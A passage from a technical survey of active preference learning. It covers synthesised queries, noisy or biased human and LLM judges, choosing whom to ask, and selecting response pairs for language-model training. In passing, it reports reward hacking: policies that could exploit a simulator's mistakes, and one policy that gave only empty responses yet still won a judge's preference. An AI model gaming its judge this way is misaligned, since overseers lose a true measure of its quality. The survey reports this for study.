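In some tasks the system can show people the ideal pair directly, but in others it has to choose from existing items, such as summaries that someone has already written, and there may be no item at the ideal point. The usual solution is to replace each ideal point with its nearest real neighbour. This can ruin the comparison even if both neighbours are close. Suppose the ideal pair differs only in temperature, but one neighbour is slightly louder and the other slightly quieter. The answer then depends on volume too. In a sparse dataset, both points may even have the same nearest neighbour.

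Nadagouda and colleagues propose two methods that evaluate the pair as a whole. Both use a quick filter to shortlist real pairs, then calculate the information gain of those on the list.

The filter in the first method, Pair M-dist, estimates how much information a substitution would lose. At the ideal query z* the information gain is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero, and for a nearby pair z the loss is approximately:

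½ (z − z*)ᵀ M (z − z*)

The matrix M describes how sharply the information gain curves downwards in each direction. A large change in a direction that hardly affects the gain then counts for less than a small change in a direction that affects it strongly. M is a 2d × 2d matrix, so calculating it takes a lot of computation when the dimension d is large.

For high-dimensional data, Pair Opt-dist instead checks pairs for the properties of the ideal query. It sums two penalties, one for a midpoint away from μ and one for a difference between the items that departs from 2rv. The first penalty is lighter in directions where the user's preference is still uncertain. The second has a low weight, so that the filter doesn't reject too many pairs for being slightly too close or too far apart.

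In simulations with five randomly drawn users, Info-Synth located the user's ideal point more accurately than random synthesis. It was about as accurate as an earlier synthesis method when answers had almost no noise and clearly more accurate when they were noisier, but the earlier method assumed a different response model. The two filters affected computing time more than accuracy. With 100 items in 10 dimensions, Pair M-dist matched a full search through all pairs in less time, whereas a method based on nearest neighbours stopped improving early. On three users' recorded comparisons of Reddit post summaries, Pair Opt-dist discarded 40 percent of the pairs and still predicted preferences about as well as the full search. Discarding 80 percent was faster still but took somewhat more queries to reach the same accuracy.

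This is expected, since synthesis makes no additional queries available when every query has to come from a fixed set. Its advantage in that case is that the algorithm can use the ideal query to guide its search of the set.

In the third experiment, Info-Synth used its ideal queries directly to tune three settings of a controller that steers a simulated wheeled robot along a path. The resulting controller tracked the path better than those tuned with random queries or a search through sampled candidates, although the search sometimes came close. Controller settings suit free synthesis well, because almost any combination of numbers gives a controller that the robot can run and a person can watch.

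However, a program supplied the preferences in this experiment, and it answered more randomly as the two tracking errors became more similar. It never treated two controllers as too different to compare, so the experiment can't support this response model's distinctive assumption that some are, which would have to be tested with real people.

### Letting controllers produce the queries

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) compares a pool method and a synthesis method on one control task. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC) to plan forces on the outer two of three masses connected by springs, which have to come to rest. The algorithm learns the controller's objective from comparisons between trajectories. A program labels each comparison, choosing the trajectory that settles sooner or, in a tie, the one with the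 lower peak force.

The pool method multiplies uncertainty, which is highest when the predicted answer is 50:50, by diversity. Diversity is the candidate pair's distance from the nearest labelled pair plus the distance between its two trajectories. The second distance is included because two almost identical trajectories always look uncertain, which is also a problem for volume removal. Using both distances generally worked better than using only one.

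The synthesis method generates trajectories by running controllers, without optimising the trajectories themselves. It picks a starting state far from earlier ones, runs the current learned controller from there, and pairs the resulting trajectory with one from a controller drawn at random from the initial set and those learned in earlier rounds. Both trajectories start from the same state, because otherwise people would prefer the one that began closer to rest, and their answers would carry no information about the quality of control.

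Both methods began with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more. El Hasnaouy and colleagues then tested the controllers from 200 starting states and compared them with one that had learned from 300 labelled pairs.

| | 300 labels | Pool method, 40 labels | Synthesis, 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average settling time (steps) | 8.86 | 8.48 | 9.55 |
| Longest settling time (steps) | 17 | 13 | 19 |
| Starting states where the program preferred it to the 300-label controller | – | 101 | 98 |

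With 40 labels, both methods also beat random selection from the pool. The numbers in the last row are nearly equal, but the pool controller settled sooner in 66 cases and the synthesis controller in only 37. The synthesis controller won the other 61 of its 98 cases by using less force after tying on settling time.

The count of 40 labels slightly understates how many a person would have to give. In every round, El Hasnaouy and colleagues trained two versions of the objective and kept the one with the shorter worst-case settling time in a separate test. They point out that in practice a person would have to make this choice, which would take more queries. They also warn that the synthesis method has no exploration term and can get stuck. Its trajectories are realistic because actual controllers produce them, but for the same reason they can't include a much better way to control the masses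 until a controller finds it.

### Questions written by language models

A language model can write new questions that people understand, which removes much of the difficulty that Baum and Lang met. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to interview users about what they wanted, using open questions or invented edge cases for them to judge. In tasks on content recommendation, moral reasoning and the validation of email addresses, the answers were often more informative than instructions users wrote themselves or examples they labelled. Users also said that the interview took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of. Li and colleagues prompted the model to ask informative questions, but it didn't calculate how informative they were.

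Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) added that calculation in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. A language model first proposes features that might matter to the user. The algorithm keeps a posterior over the features' weights and uses expected information gain to choose an abstract comparison between feature values. The language model then turns this comparison into an ordinary question. Writing an item to match the comparison is another way to map an ideal query to a real one. In user studies, the combination did better than earlier methods that relied on a language model or on Bayesian design alone.

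*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead of a fixed list of features. The model generates hypotheses about the final answer and writes candidate questions, and its predictions supply the probabilities in the two-term formula for information gain. With eight equally likely hypotheses, a reliably answered yes-or-no question that splits them evenly gives 1 bit of information, while one that singles out a single hypothesis gives 0.54 bits on average. The method did substantially better than prompting the model for a good question, both in Twenty Questions and in inferring users' preferences.

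These methods are limited by the hypotheses the language model generates. If none of them includes a passenger who gets carsick, no question about carsickness will score well, however much the answer would change the driving. The score also measures how much information an answer would provide rather than its VOI, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant estimates directly.

### Four sources of queries

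The table compares pool selection with three ways of producing new queries. In generate-then-select, a model produces many candidates and an acquisition function chooses among them. For example, an algorithm may sample several responses from a language model and pick two to compare. Free optimisation adjusts a query to maximise the acquisition function's score.

| | Reach | Realism | Computing cost | Typical failure |
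|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool selection | Only cases already in the data | High, because the items are real | One score per candidate, which adds up when every pair is a candidate | The pool lacks the hazard or trade-off that matters |
| On-policy sampling | What the current policy does, plus any variation added to it | High if the policy runs in the real environment or an accurate simulator | Low, because training already runs the policy | Queries never show a better or more dangerous alternative |
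| Generate-then-select | Anything the generator is likely to produce | As good as the generator | Generating and scoring every candidate | Near-duplicates, and the generator's blind spots |
| Free optimisation | Anything the representation can express | Low without constraints, unless every point is a usable item, as with controller settings | Usually a new search for each query, but very low if a formula gives the answer | Queries that exploit errors in the score or that people can't judge |

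## Noisy answers, biased judges and unequal costs

Almost every proxy so far needs the probability of each possible label, so it depends on a model of whoever answers. Usually this is the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number, the sharpness β, which multiplies the difference in reward. With β = 0 the person answers at random, and with a very large β they almost never pick the worse option. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that most earlier work sets β to 1 or another fixed value. A wrong value affects both which query the algorithm chooses and what it infers from the label.

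### When the assumed sharpness is wrong

Suppose a car has eight equally likely hypotheses about a passenger's reward function and can ask the passenger to make one of three comparisons between options A and B. In the close comparison, A has the higher reward under four hypotheses and B under the other four, always by 1 unit. In the clear one, A is higher under three and B under five, by 5 units. In the extreme one, A is higher under one and B under seven, by 20 units. The passenger's real sharpness is 1. The table gives the expected information gain, in bits, that the car would calculate.

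| Assumed sharpness | Close | Clear | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (too high) | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.544 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.160 | 0.898 | 0.544 |
| 0.1 (too low) | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.223 |

With the correct value of β, the car asks the clear comparison. If it overestimates β, it assumes a difference of 1 unit is obvious to the passenger and picks the close comparison because the hypotheses split evenly on the answer. That answer actually provides 0.160 bits. If it underestimates β, it assumes only a gap of 20 units is large enough to overcome the noise, so it picks the extreme comparison, although seven of the eight hypotheses already agree on the answer.

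The overconfident and underconfident cars also make different errors in their posteriors. On the close comparison, the passenger picks the worse option 27 percent of the time. After such a mistake, the overconfident car puts the odds at about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the four wrong hypotheses, when they should be 2.7 to 1. It also values repeating the question at less than 0.001 bits, so it is unlikely to discover the error. The underconfident car learns too slowly. If the passenger picks A in the extreme comparison, only one hypothesis is still credible, but the car gives it a probability of only 51 percent. A second identical answer would raise that to 89 percent.

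Ghosal and colleagues prove that this asymmetry is general. If a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, but if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function stays among the best-fitting ones whatever β is. The researchers therefore recommend choosing a lower β when unsure. This advice is safer for interpreting labels than for choosing queries, as the extreme comparison shows. In one of their simulations, people were much more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations, and using a default β of 1 for both led the algorithm to ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

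To estimate β, researchers told people to answer as if a given reward function were their own, then found the value that best explained the answers. In a study with seven users, the fitted value improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people rarely erred. It helped most when the algorithm chose between demonstrations and comparisons.

Without a known reward of this kind, Kaufmann and colleagues note, β is not identifiable, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. A neural reward model that sets its own scale can therefore make up for a wrong β if one person gives all the labels, but not if several people differ in sharpness. As another safeguard, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. One label can then shift the odds by a factor of at most 19, so the overconfident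 car could not have reached 22,000 to 1.

If a person's errors aren't the kind the algorithm assumes, no value of β can correct for them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An algorithm that assumes Bradley-Terry noise infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. In the paper's simulations, reward learning suffered far more when the algorithm assumed the wrong type of irrationality than when it modelled the irrationality correctly.

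### Simulated teachers who err, skip and call ties

Most experiments in simulated control use a program as the teacher, and it always picks the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref*, a benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), adds five teachers that do not always do so.

| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 |
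| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10 percent of its labels at random |
| Skipping | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Tying | Calls a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies the weight of a step by 0.9 for every step that follows it |

For a clip of 50 steps, the short-sighted teacher puts about 65 percent of the weight on the last 10. The learning algorithms received no information about which teacher they had.

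Wrong labels hurt performance the most. PEBBLE and an older type of algorithm both learned fairly well from teachers that answered perfectly, skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly with teachers that were noisy or made mistakes. Softening the labels to allow for errors barely helped. On the hard task of four-legged walking, ties and skipped pairs produced better policies than perfect labels, possibly because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips trains the reward model to find a difference where there is almost none.

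Lee and colleagues compared selection rules only on the four-legged task, with ten runs for each rule. They report one overall ranking rather than one for each teacher. Ensemble disagreement and the entropy of the predicted label performed best. Choosing varied queries to cover the space of behaviour was slower and no better than random selection, and adding coverage to either uncertainty rule didn't improve the results.

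Entropy did well despite its preference for noisy queries. Only the noisy teacher concentrates its errors on close pairs. The other five either make no random errors or make them equally often on every pair, which leaves few especially noisy queries for entropy to choose. With the tying teacher, both uncertainty rules received more ties than the other rules and still trained better policies. A tie is informative if the reward model had predicted a clear winner.

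### Choosing whom to ask

Labels usually come from many people, and an algorithm that knows how they differ can choose the person as well as the query. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) shows that a noisier person can be more informative than a more accurate one. Suppose everyone agrees that A is better than B, and the algorithm needs to know whether the difference is 0.5 or 3 units. An accurate person with β = 10 picks A more than 99 percent of the time in both cases, so the answer carries about 0.003 bits. A noisier person with β = 1 picks A 62 percent of the time if the difference is 0.5 and 95 percent if it is 3, so the answer carries 0.13 bits.

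Barnett and colleagues' algorithm queries the person whose answer is expected to improve the accuracy of the posterior most. In simulations with 21 people, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, it first queried people with high β, whose answers could show which option was better, and then noisier people, whose answers could show by how much. It learned the reward weights more accurately than a rule that always queried the person with the highest β. Barnett and colleagues call their criterion value of information, but it measures errors in beliefs about the reward, not the effect on a policy.

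They also warn against choosing people by volume removal, because sharper people remove more volume without necessarily teaching more. But volume removal gives its maximum score to someone who answers at random, as it does to a comparison of two identical trajectories.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), the system at each step either acts and earns a reward it can't see, or chooses a person and asks them to compare two items. A tree search looks several steps ahead and compares the later benefit of an answer with the cost of asking and the reward lost by not acting. This is much closer to VOI than a measure of information alone.

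One of their examples is a system that recommends conferences to a student. At first it doesn't know which kinds of paper are most relevant. To choose the best conference, it must learn how much more relevant papers on applications are than papers on benchmarks, not just the order of relevance. The system should recommend ICLR if an applications paper scores 8, and ICML if it scores 6. It can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50.

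Across 20 such problems, the planning system earned more reward than systems that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also earned more when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. But the fixed-period systems always asked the professor with β = 0.01, whose answers are barely better than a coin toss, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of planning. Choosing the professor was also bound to help, because two of the three were almost useless.

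A second experiment, a simulated vaccine trial, used COVID-19 tests instead of people as the source of answers. The options were a symptom survey costing $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory test at $62. The planner found the best vaccine with few tests. But it earned slightly less reward, which it was meant to maximise, than a system that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone, so its tests did not quite recover their cost. The random system never learned which vaccine worked best.

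Freedman and colleagues also offer a way to compare people's sharpness, β, without knowing the reward. If everyone answers the same comparison many times, each person's log-odds of picking the better item are proportional to their β. Someone who picks it 95 percent of the time is about three times as sharp as someone who picks it 73 percent of the time. The method assumes that everyone wants the same thing, so a person with unusual preferences would look careless. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely.

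### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

With language models, the cheaper labeller is often another model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model to score most pairs of responses and sends the ones it is uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before judging.

Their reward model reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately. Two such models can give different scores to every response to a prompt yet agree on every comparison, so the spread of their scores can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. The last layer of the pairwise model is an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty is high when a pair lies far from the training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold, the pair goes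 to the judge. The method targets epistemic uncertainty because a stronger judge can do little about pairs on which people disagree.

The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on two benchmarks, compared with sending the same number of pairs at random.

| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
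|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| About 10% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| About 25% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| About 43% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Uncertain pairs take the judge longer, so the number of calls understates the time spent on them. Sending a quarter of RewardBench to the judge took 540 seconds when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they were chosen at random. Routing by uncertainty was still more efficient, reaching 89.2 percent accuracy in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1 percent.

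The effect on trained policies was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the win rate rose from 28.1 percent without the judge to 29.8 percent when the judge handled 18 percent of the pairs. When it handled a similar number of randomly chosen pairs, the win rate was 28.5 percent.

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, is itself a model, and its verdicts were not always better. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, it scored 95.5 percent alone, while the combined system scored 98.3 percent at the highest routing level tested. Xu, Lu and colleagues only suggest sending uncertain pairs to human annotators. They use each verdict once, to update the policy, and do not retrain the reward model on it.

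### Sending doubtful pairs to people

In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model first labels the whole dataset, and a reward model learns from these labels. The algorithm then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. Labels near the bottom are probably wrong because they conflict with the patterns in the rest. The algorithm automatically reverses the lowest labels, sends the pairs just above them to people for labelling, retrains the reward model and repeats. On two standard preference datasets, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6 to 7 percent as many human labels.

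The method finds inconsistent mistakes more easily than consistent ones. If the language model always preferred longer responses, the reward model would learn the same preference, and the mislabelled pairs would appear near the top of the list, among those that look most reliable. People check a sample of that region, but it makes up less than 0.1 percent of the data.

According to *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), human labels are also more useful where the judge lacks evidence than where people disagree. Lail's model counts the judge's prediction as some number of human labels. Suppose the judge predicts that people will split 80:20, and this counts as five labels. If ten people then split evenly, the estimate becomes 60:40. The more evidence there is, the less the next label can change the estimate, however divided people are.

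Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people for whether one sentence followed from the other. When a tenth of the pairs were sent for human labels, ranking them by epistemic uncertainty removed 83 percent more error than ranking by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well, because the judge was roughly equally reliable on all of them. The test is therefore stronger evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty than for this way of estimating them.

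The judge's stated confidence was unreliable. In a separate test with descriptions of weighted dice, it averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when the judge's predictions were almost exactly right.

A human label can also improve the judge's other labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrieves human-labelled pairs similar to the one being judged and shows them to the language models as examples. This helps most when the human labels cover the kinds of pair that the models mislabel.

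### Bias that selection brings out

Another approach is to measure a judge's bias on a sample of human labels and correct for it. *DIAL* (2026) calibrates a panel of judges this way and does well even with so few human comparisons that a model fitted to them alone often has no finite solution. However, *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction made on one set of comparisons can fail once an algorithm starts choosing which comparisons to ask for.

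Suppose people don't care whether a response uses bullet points, but a judge picks the response with bullet points 60 percent of the time on factual questions and 40 percent of the time on personal ones. On an even mix of questions the errors cancel, and a reward model gives bullet points a weight of 0. If a selection rule scores the factual questions as more informative and takes 80 percent of its comparisons from them, the same judge picks bullet points in 56 percent of the comparisons, and the fitted weight rises to 0.24.

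To describe the general case, let δ be the judge's probability of preferring A minus people's probability, and let X be the difference in features between A and B. The average of δ × X measures how far the judge's errors push the learned reward in each direction. For the selected comparisons it is:

bias(selected) = bias(reference) + E[(w − 1) × δ × X]

Here w is a comparison's frequency among the selected ones divided by its frequency in the reference set, and E is an average over the reference set. In the example, the first term is zero. Factual questions have w = 1.6 and δ = 0.1, personal ones have w = 0.4 and δ = −0.1, and each group contributes 0.03 to the second term. The bias is therefore 0.06, the gap between 56 and 50 percent.

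The proposed remedy, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), estimates the reward and the judge's bias together. It represents the judge's log-odds as the human log-odds plus a weighted sum of features that capture the bias. A comparison is then useful only if it helps to tell the two apart. With one reward weight and one bias weight, the information left about the reward is:

effective information = A − C² / D

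A is the apparent information about the reward, D is the information about the bias, and C is the overlap. Suppose the judge may favour length, and the more helpful response in every selected pair is also longer by the same amount. Helpfulness and length then have identical effects on the labels, so the effective information is zero. If the more helpful response is longer in half the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the rest, no information is lost. If it is longer in 80 percent of the pairs and shorter in 20 percent, 36 percent of the apparent information is lost.

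NAOD chooses the set of comparisons that minimises the expected loss to the policy, so it ignores errors in the reward that wouldn't change the policy. Du and colleagues tested it on recorded human and judge preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. They averaged the results over 17 judges and 15 budget combinations, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels.

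| Comparisons labelled by the judge | Estimated regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no new human labels | 8.86 | 57.8 |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2 |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.1 |
| Most information about the reward, weighted by policy | 2.81 | 58.2 |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3 |

Selecting queries by entropy produced a worse policy than collecting no new labels. This would follow from the decomposition if the judge's errors lined up on the uncertain comparisons, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. NAOD had 29 percent less regret than the same design without the bias adjustment, and did better in 14 of 15 random splits of the data.

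But the gain in predicting people's choices was tiny, and the regret was measured against a reward fitted to other human labels from the same archive. NAOD also needs information about the form of the bias. In the experiment, this came from 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels, none of which counted towards the budget. In a synthetic test with little such past data, the design without the adjustment did better. NAOD overtook it only when there were about twice as many past examples as new labels.

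### Gain per unit of cost

When some labels take longer to give than others, a natural rule is to rank queries by expected information gain per minute. Suppose a quick rating takes half a minute and yields 0.1 bits, while a careful comparison takes 5 minutes and yields 0.5. Each comparison is more informative, but an hour of ratings yields 12 bits and an hour of comparisons only 6, provided that every new rating is as informative as the first. This ranking doesn't require an exchange rate between bits and minutes, as the stopping rule that subtracts time from information gain does, but without an exchange rate it can't determine when to stop querying.

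Choosing queries by this ratio can waste a small time budget. Suppose 10 minutes remain, and the choice is between a rating that yields 0.1 bits in one minute and a test ride that yields 0.9 bits in 10 minutes. The rating has the higher ratio, but asking for it leaves too little time for the ride. If there is time for only one more query, the best choice is the most valuable one that fits.

Dividing by cost also magnifies errors in the estimate of gain. If the passenger can answer the worthless question about the radio in a second, it will outrank almost any question about driving. The cost estimate can be wrong too. Assigning every label the same cost understates the cost of difficult queries if they take longer to answer, as the uncertain pairs did for DeepSeek-R1. Ghosal and colleagues leave the time and mental effort of each kind of feedback out of their selection rule, and say that future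 work should include them.

Language models have made the price differences between sources of labels very large. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared ways of labelling hate speech on TikTok. Human labels for 530 actively selected comments cost $44, while a language model labelled 25,000 comments for $29. Classifiers trained on the model's labels were clearly better in three of four cases and about equal in the fourth. A human label cost 8 cents and a model label about a tenth of a cent, so selection would have had to make each human label roughly 70 times as useful to compete.

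That calculation treats every judge label as new evidence, but labels from one judge share its bias. Suppose each label, human or not, measures a difference in reward with an error variance of 1, and the judge's labels also share a bias with a variance of 0.01. After n judge labels, the variance of the estimate is 1/n + 0.01, which never falls below 0.01. At the prices above, a dollar spent on judge labels reduces the variance much more at first than a dollar spent on human labels. After about 750 judge labels, human labels reduce it more per dollar, and after 10,000 they reduce it about 140 times as much. A ranking based on the first label's gain per dollar would still place the judge first.

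## Selecting comparisons for language models

Algorithms that select comparisons for language models usually use a form of generate-then-select. They sample several responses to a prompt, score every pair with an acquisition function and send the highest-scoring pair for labelling. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Scoring them all takes little extra computation, because the large network processes each response only once, and small heads on top of it do the remaining computation. Some versions also update the language model after each batch of labels, so the next responses to be compared come from a better policy.

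### Infomax and double Thompson sampling

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested four rules for choosing the pair of responses to compare. Passive selection takes two responses at random. Boltzmann selection uses a single reward model and favours responses with a high predicted reward. The other two rules need an ensemble of reward models. Infomax, like Christiano and colleagues' rule, chooses the pair with the highest variance across the members' predictions. Double Thompson sampling draws a member at random and takes the response that member rates highest, then repeats this to get the second response. If the two responses are the same, it repeats the second draw up to 30 times, and if they still match, it picks the second response at random.

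Suppose four ensemble members assign these rewards to four responses:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Response B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Response C | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Response D | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

All four ensemble members rate responses A and B above C and D, but they disagree about which of A and B is better and which of C and D is worse. Each member gives C a probability of either 0.98 or 0.02 of being preferred to D, with a variance of 0.23 across members. For A against B, the probabilities are 0.73 or 0.27, with a variance of 0.05. Infomax asks about C and D because their variance is higher, but the answer has no value for this prompt because the system would give neither response. Double Thompson sampling asks about A and B because every member rates one of them highest. A single answer raises the expected reward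 of the system's response from 2.5 to about 2.73.

In the experiments, Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt. The ensemble had ten heads on Gemini Nano's frozen network. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model that Dwaracherla and colleagues built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences. To test each rule, they had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to a new prompt, took the one with the highest learned reward, and used the simulator to compare it with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

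Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the result of 30,000 random ones. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it gathers information whether or not it helps to find good responses. Early in training, comparing two bad responses can still help with other prompts because the reward model learns what makes a response bad, but later there is less of this to learn.

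The simulator's labels were noisy, so clean labels can't explain the saving. Given the same pair twice, the simulator produced the same label only about 62 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. But the test suited double Thompson sampling, because the score depended on finding the best of 100 responses, so mistakes in ranking the poor ones didn't affect it, and the language model itself never changed.

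### A tenfold saving with online training

A later Google DeepMind study by some of the same researchers, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), trained the language model too. It used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 responses, and the algorithm chose the pair with the highest variance in choice probability across 100 ensemble members. The ensemble was an epistemic network, which increased the number of parameters by well under 5 percent. After every 64 labels, the algorithm updated the reward model and then the policy.

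Asghari and colleagues compared this system, which they call information-directed exploration, with three others.

| | Policy that writes the responses | Choice of pair | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model throughout | Random | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | Replaced every 25,600 labels | Random | From the start each time |
| Online | Adjusted every 64 labels | Random two of 16 | Continuous |
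| Information-directed | Adjusted every 64 labels | Highest variance among 16 | Continuous |

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000. Performance was measured by win rate on 1,000 new prompts, which is the average probability that a judge prefers the trained policy's response to the starting model's. Periodic and online training also did much better than offline training. The paper calls the gains from online learning and from uncertainty-guided selection both enormous, but the tenfold reduction in labels combines the two, and there is no separate figure for selection.

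The difference between the online and information-directed curves is the closest thing to a test of selection, but two other changes could contribute to it. First, the information-directed system replaces the reward model's linear head with a small network. This change didn't improve the other systems, so it probably explains little of the difference. Second, selection also changes the pairs used to train the policy. In the online recipe, which the information-directed system largely follows, queried pairs make up a quarter of the response pairs in each policy update. A more varied pair could therefore improve the policy directly as well as through its label.

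The step from offline to online training combines several changes too. For a response Y and an alternative Y′, the online algorithm changes the probability of Y in proportion to:

p(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

The reward model supplies p, and ε is a small positive constant. Without ε, the win rate rose and then collapsed, a problem that Asghari and colleagues also report for earlier online methods. The online versions train the policy mainly on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, whereas the offline version uses random pairs, so some of the apparent benefit of fresh responses may come from a better training procedure.

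Examples in the paper suggest that selection helps partly by avoiding pairs of responses that say the same thing. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing two of 16 responses at random will often produce a pair with the same meaning, and a label comparing them provides little information. A rule that discarded near-duplicates and then chose at random might capture part of the gain without an ensemble, but the study did not test such a rule.

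The variance rule is the same as infomax, which had performed less well in the earlier study. It may have done better here because the policy kept improving, so its 16 responses included fewer bad ones for infomax to waste labels on. The study has no results for double Thompson sampling, which might have done better still.

All the labels came from a simulator rather than from people. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learning algorithm assumed. The simulator also scored the final policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have done well.

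The abstract also projects a thousandfold gain, with 1 million labels doing the work of 1 billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rates of the information-directed and offline systems:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and the fit determines a and b for each system. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ is the value of b for the information-directed system and b₂ is the value for the offline one. If the gain rises from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at 1 million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels, the most that anyone measured, to 1 billion, which is 5,000 times as many.

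### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* came to a much less favourable conclusion about selection, using a different training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy then defines an implicit reward for a response y to a prompt x:

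r(x, y) = k × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the frozen copy and k is a constant. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely.

The selection rule first kept the prompts whose responses had the highest entropy, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Neither quantity measures epistemic uncertainty. A request for a poem about autumn has many likely responses, and so high entropy, even if the model can predict exactly what the reader will like. A large difference in implicit reward means the policy already predicts with confidence which response the human will prefer. The label is surprising only if that prediction is wrong, and the rule does not estimate how likely that is.

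The study trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. Three reward models and several models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family supplied the labels. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. With GPT-5 as judge, the policy trained on random pairs beat its starting version 54.7 percent of the time, while the one trained on selected pairs did so 49.0 percent of the time and so was no better than before training. The other differences were often small compared with the variation between the three runs of each combination.

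Selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle against 9. If each cycle covers one training batch of 64 pairs, the extra time is less than 3 seconds per label. That would add a lot to the time a model needs to label a pair, but little to the time a person needs to read two long responses. The stronger objection is that the extra computation produced no consistent improvement.

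Selected pairs did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With selected pairs, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. Large differences between the runs suggest that a few collapses caused most of the drop. In one of them, the policy gave only empty responses by the end of training, yet the judge still preferred it to the starting model more than 70 percent of the time.

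The protection wasn't reliable. On instruction-following prompts, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters lost 9.4 points on average with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that random responses from the current policy may already be so informative that selection can add little. But the study tested only one selection rule, and a rule based on an ensemble might have behaved differently.

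### Pairs with a large gap in quality

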